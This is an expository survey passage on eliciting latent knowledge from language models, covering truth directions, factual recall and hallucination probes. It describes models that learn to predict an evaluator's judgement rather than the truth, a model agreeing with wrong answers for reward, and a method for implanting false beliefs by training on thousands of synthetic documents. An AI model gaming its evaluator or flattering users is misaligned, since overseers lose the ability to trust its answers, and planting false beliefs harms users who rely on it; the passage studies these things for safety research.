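If probes are uncertain, researchers can instead try to train the model to answer honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a limit on this approach. It represents the situation as a causal diagram that includes the fact in question, the information available to the AI, its answer, an evaluator's judgement and the resulting reward. An answer is truthful if it matches the fact, and honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model of the world. For example, a football referee who trusts a good linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful.

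Friedl and colleagues show that, given enough information, honest answers and truthful answers are the same for highly capable AIs, meaning those whose answers earn the most reward possible in every training situation. Rewarding truth in training therefore looks like a sensible way to get honesty. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the AI is never wrong about what it observes.

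Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the training set. An AI that predicts whether the code is correct and an AI that predicts the engineer's label earn the same reward in training. Their answers differ only after training, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of AI an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator. Their main theorem covers any training strategy that does not favour one AI over another when both earn the maximum reward in training. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every AI that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator.

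The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty by showing that training on behaviour may produce a simulator, but it does not show how likely this is. The result also follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference, under which a strategy may output anything that fits the data, because something dishonest fits the data. Real training, however, tends to favour some solutions over others, and Christiano and colleagues had already left open which of their two reporters it would find. The theorem adds a precise statement of the conditions to their argument.

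How models generalise in practice therefore has to be tested. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem using behaviour alone, though it does not discuss the theorem. Its prompts describe how reliable the model's evaluator is. In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model judged a user's answers to simple addition problems, and the reward for agreeing with wrong answers depended on how suggestible the evaluator was. The model was then tested with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who cannot be swayed at all. It accepted 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% after ordinary training on the same rewards. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. The theorem still applies, because many ways of extending the pattern to a perfect evaluator fit the same training data.

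Methods that read internal states can avoid the theorem's assumption. Friedl and colleagues define an AI only by its answers in each situation, so their framework contains no hidden states. Two systems that give the same answers throughout training may still compute them differently, as the translator and the simulator do. A strategy that detects this difference and rewards the translator is not indifferent between them. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on feedback based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks.

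However, access to internal states does not guarantee success. *ELK prize results* describes a contest that attracted 197 proposals, run by the Alignment Research Center, which also published Christiano and colleagues' report. Several proposals would penalise a reporter for using too many of the predictor's internal states, in the hope that a simulator needs more of them than a translator. The organisers replied that what a person will believe can sometimes depend on fewer states than what is true, so the penalty could favour the simulator. They wanted a method that works on every network they could imagine, and their counterexamples describe hypothetical networks, so a probe could fail this standard and still work on the models people build.

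## How training gives rise to a truth direction, and what false documents do to it

Every method for eliciting latent knowledge assumes that the network represents what is true. It is not obvious why a language model would, since training rewards it for predicting the next token whether the text is true or false.

Some researchers have concluded that a system trained this way cannot represent truth. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together without reference to meaning. A year later, Murray Shanahan argued that such a model only computes which words are likely to come next, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether the words are true. In his view, a model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

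Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a model's final output is a prediction about tokens, but reply that something like beliefs might help it predict well. For example, a model that can add has an advantage in predicting what follows "37 + 15 =" in a textbook. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* extends the point to systems in general, arguing that we can often expect a system to track the truth because doing so helps it do something else.

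The argument is limited because information about what is true helps a model predict text only where the text is true. On a web page full of popular misconceptions, a model does better by predicting the misconceptions. To predict both accurate and inaccurate pages well, it needs to represent the facts and infer whether the writer tends to get them right.

### What one statement reveals about the next

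Suppose that 80% of sources always give the right answer, while the other 20% choose evenly between a right and a wrong option. Before reading anything from a source, a model should expect its next statement to be right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter with probability p, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

which is about 0.47 bits for p = 0.9.

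If the source's first statement is right, the probability that the source is truthful rises to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The next statement is then right with probability 0.94, and the uncertainty about it falls to 0.31 bits. If the first statement is wrong, the source must be one of the guessers, and the uncertainty about its next statement is 1 bit. The first statement is right 90% of the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.38 bits.

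A model that registers whether the first statement was right can therefore predict the second one better. The improvement here is only 0.09 bits because guessers are right half the time, and one right answer doesn't distinguish them from truthful sources. If they chose among thousands of options, their first statement would almost always be wrong and identify them as guessers, and the improvement would approach 0.72 bits.

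Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation for truth directions assumes that true and false statements in real text cluster in this way, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. As evidence, they cite a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the events were marked false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. For example, "The minister did not resign" contains an event marked false, but the sentence may be true.

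### A one-layer model that learns to tell true from false

To test whether such data is enough to produce a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small transformer on four-token sequences, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both capitals are correct in a true sequence and picked at random in a false one. The model has one attention step followed by normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard length.

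In the simplest version, attention gives equal weight to all the tokens so far, and training adjusts a single matrix that determines what each token contributes. After training, a country adds support for its own capital as an answer and subtracts a marker for itself. A capital does roughly the reverse, by adding a marker for its country and subtracting support for itself as an answer:

| Token | Contribution |
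|---|---|
| France | + answer "Paris" − marker "France" |
| Paris | + marker "France" − answer "Paris" |
| Rome | + marker "Italy" − answer "Rome" |

The contributions of "France" and "Paris" cancel. Those of "France" and "Rome" have nothing in common, so all four terms remain and the hidden state has a larger norm.

Normalisation turns this difference in length into a direction that a linear probe can detect. Every hidden state at this position includes the same fixed component of size 1, which marks the position. If each contribution above also has size 1, the whole hidden state has a length of √2 after "France Paris" and √3 after "France Rome". Dividing by the length shrinks the fixed component to 0.71 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a linear probe can separate true from false pairs in this model only after normalisation.

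The same cancellation helps the model predict the last token. When the model reaches "Japan", it adds support for "Tokyo". After "France Paris", no support for another capital remains, and dividing by a smaller length makes the score for "Tokyo" larger, so the model gives it a high probability. After "France Rome", the leftover support for "Paris" equals the support for "Tokyo", so the prediction is more spread out, which is appropriate because the last capital in a false sequence is random.

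Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of the model, using 512 subjects and making 99% of the sequences true. The model learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and completed more than 99% of true sequences correctly, but it was just as confident after a false statement as after a true one. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements. This order makes sense, because a model must store "Paris" before it can detect that "Rome" does not match.

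The direction took longer to appear when a higher proportion of sequences were true, but it still appeared when 99.9% were. With trainable attention, it never appeared when all of them were true, because the model learned to ignore the first pair, which doesn't help predict the second. (In the simplest version, where attention is fixed, the direction formed even without false examples.) The truth signal in the model with trainable attention therefore seems to depend on training text that is sometimes false.

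In this small world, the capital that the training data usually give for a country counts as the true one. If the data had paired France with Rome 99% of the time, the same mechanism would have marked "France Rome" as true.

### Checks in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained small transformers of two to nine layers on pairs of ordinary English sentences that were either both true or both false. They also tested Llama3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability it assigned to the correct final word was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its hidden states towards "true" along a difference-of-means direction tended to raise that probability. This suggests that the direction has some effect on how strongly false sentences earlier in the text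 affect the model's predictions.

For Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published versions saved throughout training, they could follow the development over time. They gave each version a series of statements that were all true or all false, then measured how often it completed a final fact correctly and how well a linear probe could tell the two kinds of series apart:

| Training steps | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
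|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here, possibly because a real model is continually trained on new facts while it is still learning to use the old ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also did not find evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible route. The evidence from large models is stronger for an incentive to separate true from false than for this mechanism.

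A model's answers can develop much less smoothly than these figures suggest. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of OLMo3, another open model. Their prompts contained obviously true and obviously false claims, correctly labelled, followed by a claim that is surprising or commonly misjudged, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly between versions, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. At some points in training, the model apparently relied on what sounds true rather than what is true. Wen and colleagues did not probe hidden states, so a truth direction may have been present throughout without determining the answers.

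### Errors that follow a rule

In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, false statements are random and true ones are predictable, so the model could have been learning predictability rather than truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, separated truth from predictability. The training text contained each mathematics problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would assign 50% probability to the correct solution and divide the other 50% among all the possible wrong ones.

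When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights modestly preferred the correct solution (59%). Smaller models showed no preference on this text. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the figure for the correct solution was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. In models with up to about three billion weights, the figure stayed close to 50%. The correct solution was preferred over one differently built false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, but it is unclear why.

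The models favoured the false rule when it appeared more often than the correct one. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Similarly, they showed no preference for the original Wikipedia paragraphs when half of the text consistently replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo.

These models are small, and Krestnikov looked only at their outputs. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that learning to predict text favours truth as such. It seems to favour whatever is regular, so true statements have an advantage only to the extent that errors are irregular.

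### Implanting false facts

People who repeat a misconception often make the same mistake, so false statements in real text are sometimes consistent with each other. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how further training on thousands of documents that agree on a falsehood affects an already trained model. For each false claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true, and had another model turn this description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

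The 24 claims were of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some of its training text |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
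| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call depth of belief in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the claim in tasks where it was only indirectly relevant. After training on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write oven software, describe bakery safety rules and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Second, they tested whether the model maintained the claim when challenged. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they tested whether the model's hidden states for the claim resembled those for true statements.

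The researchers compared training on the documents with two other methods. One was a system prompt, instructions placed before the conversation, which told the model that the claim was true. The other, AlphaEdit, directly changes the weights that link a subject to an answer. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The system prompt worked well on indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. After training on the documents, the model used and defended most of the claims.

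The egregious claims were the main exception. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted how well the documents would work, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures.

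### What the truth probes detected

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on the altered model's hidden states for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the real answer, and counted how often it classified the implanted answer as true and the real one as false. The probe made both errors in most pairs for every kind of claim except the egregious ones.

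The system prompt reversed the probe's classifications in much the same way, even though it changed none of the weights and the model often gave up the claim when challenged. A truth probe can therefore detect what the current text supports rather than anything that persists in the model across conversations, which seriously limits its use for finding a model's beliefs.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any linear probe could distinguish the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and also used 20 facts that the documents did not cover. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The true documents were a control, because a probe that merely detected recent training would misclassify them. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all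 those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

A probe may catch an implanted claim for reasons other than the model disbelieving it. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe relied partly on whether a statement seemed normal, and the false documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Continued training on a narrow topic also leaves traces in a model's hidden states. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared hidden states before and after such training, including training on false documents, and found that the differences revealed the topic even when the models were reading unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary text removed most of this effect. Slocum and colleagues did this too, but training on their documents may still differ from ordinary training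 in ways that a probe can detect.

### Documents labelled as false

If a truth signal comes from learning which text is reliable, a clear warning should protect a model from false documents. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Some versions also listed which parts were false. The notices weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others, even though the model easily recognised the labelled documents as untrustworthy when asked directly.

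One explanation is that training rewards the model for predicting the rest of the document whether or not there is a notice. To predict "450°F" in thousands of texts about baking, the model has to store that number. It could store the number as correct only in documents with a notice, but training gives it little reason to do so when nearly all the new text gives the same number. Ravfogel and colleagues' small model learned to discount what follows a false statement because false statements in its data made the next statement unpredictable, whereas the falsehood that follows the notice in these documents is predictable.

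Telling the model to pretend had a much stronger effect. In one version, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt described the false facts and told it to act as if they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Placing the same instruction at the top of documents gave only partial protection against the false claims.

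The apparent authority of a source made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular, and found no clear effect on what the model learned. Whether the documents agreed with each other and directly repeated the claim mattered much more.

### Dependence on the training text

Training a network on altered documents approximates changing the facts. For most of the claims Slocum and colleagues tested, the probe classified what the documents said as true even though it was false, so the truth signal was insensitive by Nozick's standard. This fits Reynolds's view that a model depends on the facts through the people who wrote its training text, a history that matters for whether what the model learns could count as knowledge.

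The results with warnings and institutions suggest that, when a model is learning new claims, agreement within the text matters more than signs of reliability. Ravfogel and colleagues' account, however, gives some reason to expect the signal to follow reliable-looking text, since it describes how a model could learn to treat different sources differently.

The resistance to egregious claims shows that some correction takes place. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with much of what the model has already learned, and 40,000 documents do not fully outweigh that. But across several families of open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, the larger models accepted false claims at least as readily as the smaller ones. Giving Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, more time to think made almost no difference. Stronger models might do better if their training taught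 them to question what they have learned.

A false claim about gravity contradicts the accurate physics in the rest of the training text, which works against the model learning it. If nearly all the text shared an error, the model would have no such contrary evidence.

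## Factual recall: correct answers and errors made by the same process

A model can get a fact wrong even when its training text is correct. For example, the correct completion of "Barack Obama was born in the city of" is "Honolulu", but a model could easily answer "Chicago", because Obama made his political career there and text about him mentions the city so often. Whether the model's hidden states would show the mistake depends on how it arrives at each answer.

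### From a name to a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the main steps of factual recall in two early open models, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J with six billion. For each model, they used about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct next word is "Apple".

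In the early layers, the model builds up information about the subject at the last token of its name, in this case "Obama". Geva and colleagues observed this by converting hidden states into rankings of words, as a model does after its final layer. At the end of "Iron Man", the highest-ranked words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Most of this information came from the small networks in the early layers. Switching off ten of these in a row reduced the share of related words by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention.

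Attention then brings information to the final position, where the model produces its answer. Information from "was born in the city of" arrives first, and information about Obama follows in the middle and upper layers. The evidence for this order comes from attention knockout, which sets the attention weight between two positions to zero over several neighbouring layers, so nothing passes directly between them. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%.

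In the later layers, the model extracts the one fact that fits the sentence. Copying the hidden state at "Obama" would not be enough, because it may support "president", "Michelle" and "Chicago" as well as "Honolulu". For 68% of the sentences tested on GPT-2, at least one attention step at the final position ranked the eventual answer first among all words. In those cases, the answer's average rank at the subject's position was only about 1,000th.

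Models differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that the early small networks are important in GPT-type models, but reports that Qwen models store factual associations more in attention.

No step in this account checks whether the extracted word is correct. If the hidden state at "Obama" supports "Chicago" too strongly, the same steps could produce "Chicago". Geva and colleagues studied only correct completions, so they could not test whether errors arise this way.

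### Where correctness signals appear

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict whether its answers were correct, and found that the probes work much better at some tokens than at others. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probe works best at "Hartford", because that word determines whether the answer is correct. On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 at the answer, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best method based on output scores reached 0.75.

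The score at the end of the question cannot depend on which answer the model writes next. It probably reflects how likely the model is to answer correctly, while the higher score at "Hartford" may include information about the answer itself.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer between ten collections of questions, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. Most scores were above 0.5, but the researchers counted a probe as successful even if it gave reversed answers on the new collection. Few transferred probes did better than the model's output scores. Those that did had mostly been transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several correctness signals, each specific to a skill.

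They also asked the models each trivia question 30 times and trained probes to recognise different patterns of answers. The probes easily recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers (0.84 to 0.90). They were much worse at recognising questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). Consistent errors therefore seem to leave a weaker trace than guesses do.

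### Familiar names and confident errors

A model could avoid many errors by declining to answer questions about people it has no information on. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for the internal basis of such refusals in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are related to the transcoders described earlier but break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

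Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "LeBron James", while another responded to the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smaller chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused to answer when asked about a famous basketball player. This change also reduced the attention that later parts of the model paid to the name, which would weaken the transfer step in factual recall. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the effect may be larger than anything in normal use. The researchers avoided this problem in the opposite test, where they altered the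 weights so that the model could not write to the feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply.

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, used attribution graphs to work out how recognising a name might prevent a refusal. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the suppression lets the model answer "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin does not suppress the "can't answer" features, so the response is an apology stating that the model cannot find a record of him. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the response was an apparently random sport.

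This mechanism can fail because a model may recognise a name but be unable to recall a particular fact about the person. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model refused. It had also refused, without any intervention, to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

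Once the refusal is suppressed, the model uses associations it does have, such as Karpathy's with deep learning, to give a plausible answer that is confident but wrong. However, the interventions had to be much stronger than normal activity in the network, and some had unexpected results. For example, strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers acknowledge that they have found only part of the mechanism.

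### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

A false answer of this kind is commonly called a hallucination. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided hallucinations into two classes according to how much they depend on the subject. An associated hallucination draws on something the model has learned about the subject, such as the link between Obama and Chicago, while an unassociated hallucination does not. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", an answer it could have given for almost anyone.

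The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. (The examples about cities are only illustrations.) To classify each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

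P contains the probabilities before blocking and Q those after. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of predictions have no token in common. If blocking lowers one name from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises another from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.53. Cheang and colleagues labelled an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

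LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up only 16% of the errors, but they were much more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages:

| Subjects | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
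| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Among the most viewed people, associated hallucinations account for about 29% of the errors. They probably matter more in practice than the overall count suggests, because users are likely to ask about well-known people more often. (Whether all 12,293 answers belong in one measure of reliability is an instance of the generality problem.)

The hidden states of associated hallucinations looked much like those of correct answers. Cheang and colleagues compared hidden states at the final position in layer 25 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. The average similarity between prompts was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated ones. This is probably because little information about the person reaches the final position in unassociated hallucinations, so their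 hidden states mostly reflect the prompts' shared wording.

### Detection and refusal

The researchers then tested whether detectors could separate correct answers from each class of error. For each test they trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. The AUROC scores for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| Information used | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
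| Attention from the final position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Comparing several answers to the same prompt gave a similar result, with scores of 0.62 and 0.84. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes have trouble with errors that a model repeats.

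Cheang and colleagues also tried training the model to refuse. They took 1,000 errors of one class, replaced the answers with refusals, and mixed them with 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model refused 82% of new prompts from the class it was trained on when that class was unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% when it was associated hallucinations.

After the first kind of training, the model also refused 28% of the prompts that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. These rates are almost the same, so its refusals did not distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers. The training was only a single pass over the examples, however, and longer training might separate them better.

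### Recall or truth

According to the subtitle of Cheang and colleagues' paper, internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". Part of the evidence for this is a consequence of how they sorted the errors. They selected associated hallucinations for strong dependence on the subject, so these errors were bound to show a strong flow of attention from the subject, as correct answers do. The researchers acknowledge this, but offer as independent confirmation that corrupting the subject's hidden states strongly affects both these errors and correct answers. This test is not fully independent, because the subject's hidden states can influence the answer only through attention.

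The sorting rule probably also selects for confidence. If a model spreads its probability thinly over many possible names, it may still spread it over many of the same names when the subject is blocked, and the divergence will then be small. Confident errors would therefore tend to fall into the associated class. This could help explain why an answer's probability helped detect unassociated hallucinations but not associated ones.

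The comparison is also uneven because Cheang and colleagues classed errors with below-average divergence as unassociated but kept all correct answers in one group regardless of divergence. Part of a probe's 0.69 could therefore come from differences in how strongly the answers depend on the subject. Applying the same threshold to correct answers would make the comparison fairer.

Still, the sorting rule does not guarantee poor detection. Two answers can depend equally on the name "Obama" and yet differ in another part of the hidden state, which could record whether the extracted city is right. The probes were trained on 2,000 labelled examples and found only a weak difference, which is the best evidence for the claim. The difference is real, since the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.69 runs from 0.66 to 0.72.

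Cheang and colleagues may have looked for the signal in the wrong place. Their best probe read only the last layer, at the final position of the prompt, before the model had written its answer. Orgad and colleagues got their best results by probing the answer itself, usually in the middle to later layers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes two signals, one that depends on information passing from the question to the answer, and one that comes mainly from the generated answer, which a probe at the end of the prompt would miss.

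The claim is therefore well supported for hidden states just before a short answer about a person, in models with seven or eight billion weights. It is much less certain for hidden states at the answer itself. A good next test would be to probe the hidden states at the answer's tokens, comparing associated hallucinations with correct answers that depend just as much on the subject.

### What the question gives away

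Wikipedia page views, which come from outside the model, predicted unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the best probe's 0.93. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting that a person is obscure.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. They gave each question to a separate language model with only 22.7 million weights and trained a classifier on that model's output. The classifier had no access to LLaMA's hidden states or answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six collections of questions.

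Features of a question can predict whether a model will answer it correctly. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the topic predicts errors. Questions with two options are easier to guess than open ones. Some question sets also list only one of several correct answers, so correct answers to certain kinds of question are marked wrong.

When Seo and colleagues removed some of these shortcuts, probes on LLaMA's hidden states did worse. On the ParaRel dataset, a probe had an AUROC of 0.89 when the training and test questions came from the same subject areas, but 0.70 when they came from different ones. The question-only classifier fell further, from 0.83 to 0.58. The gap between them grew from 6 to 13 points, which suggests that the probe used some information specific to LLaMA. Seo and colleagues treat the gap as an estimate of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The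 estimate is rough, because AUROC scores aren't additive and improvements are harder to achieve near the top of the scale.

Text the model has already produced can also reveal much of what a probe detects. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a detector from the prompt, the answer, the answer's probability and the agreement between repeated answers, then added hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on a task where the model had to give the catalogue numbers of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques. On multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, the increase was 0.039 in the comparison where the detector received the most text from the answer.

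The second gain was smaller partly because there was less room for improvement. With another model on the catalogue task, knowing which numbers it had written was enough for a score of 0.98. Both gains were statistically reliable, so the hidden states contained extra information. But a probe's high score alone does not show how much of the information it used was available only inside the model.

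### When the relation supplies the answer

The type of fact also affects whether a model makes up an answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented subjects, using 15 relations with 200 subjects each. When asked which country the invented Tedoso Hall is in, one model answered "United States", although the only appropriate response was to decline.

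Lu and colleagues suspected that models invent answers more readily when one simple formula can convert subjects into answers. For each relation, they used real examples to fit a linear map from the hidden state of the subject, s, to that of the correct answer, o:

ô = W · s + b

They then measured how much closer the map's prediction came to the correct answer than the subject's own hidden state did:

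Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The score is averaged over real examples that were not used to fit the map. It was 0.94 for the country of a landmark and 0.62 for the chief executive of a company. Across the 15 relations, models invented answers more often for relations with higher scores, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the model.

One explanation is that a general rule for turning landmarks into countries will produce a country even for a landmark that doesn't exist. Naming a company's chief executive requires information about that particular company, and a model may more easily detect when that information is missing. The models were also more accurate about real subjects on relations with higher scores. The same regularity may help a model recall real facts and lead it to produce false ones.

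This evidence is only correlational. Countries and constellations are small sets with a few common members, so a model can guess a plausible one without using any map. Lu and colleagues controlled for some differences of this kind but could not rule them out. They did not alter the hidden states to test whether models use such maps to answer.

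## Whether a model knows answers that it does not give

A model that names Chicago as Obama's birthplace may have no information about the right city, or it may have information that favours Honolulu and still write "Chicago". Orgad and colleagues found signs of the second case, but showing it convincingly requires a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on which answer the model writes.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

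Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed such a measure. They collect many plausible answers to one question and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the question is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (1 / (|A| · |B|)) · Σ [S(a) > S(b)], summed over every a in A and every b in B

Here A is the set of correct answers, B is the set of incorrect ones and S is the score. The square bracket equals 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. K is much like an AUROC calculated separately for each question, so a score that only separates easy questions from hard ones won't get a high K.

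The score can come from the model's outputs or from its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output-based scores. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of the option that means "correct". The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and a proposed answer. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every output-based score.

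One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
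| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

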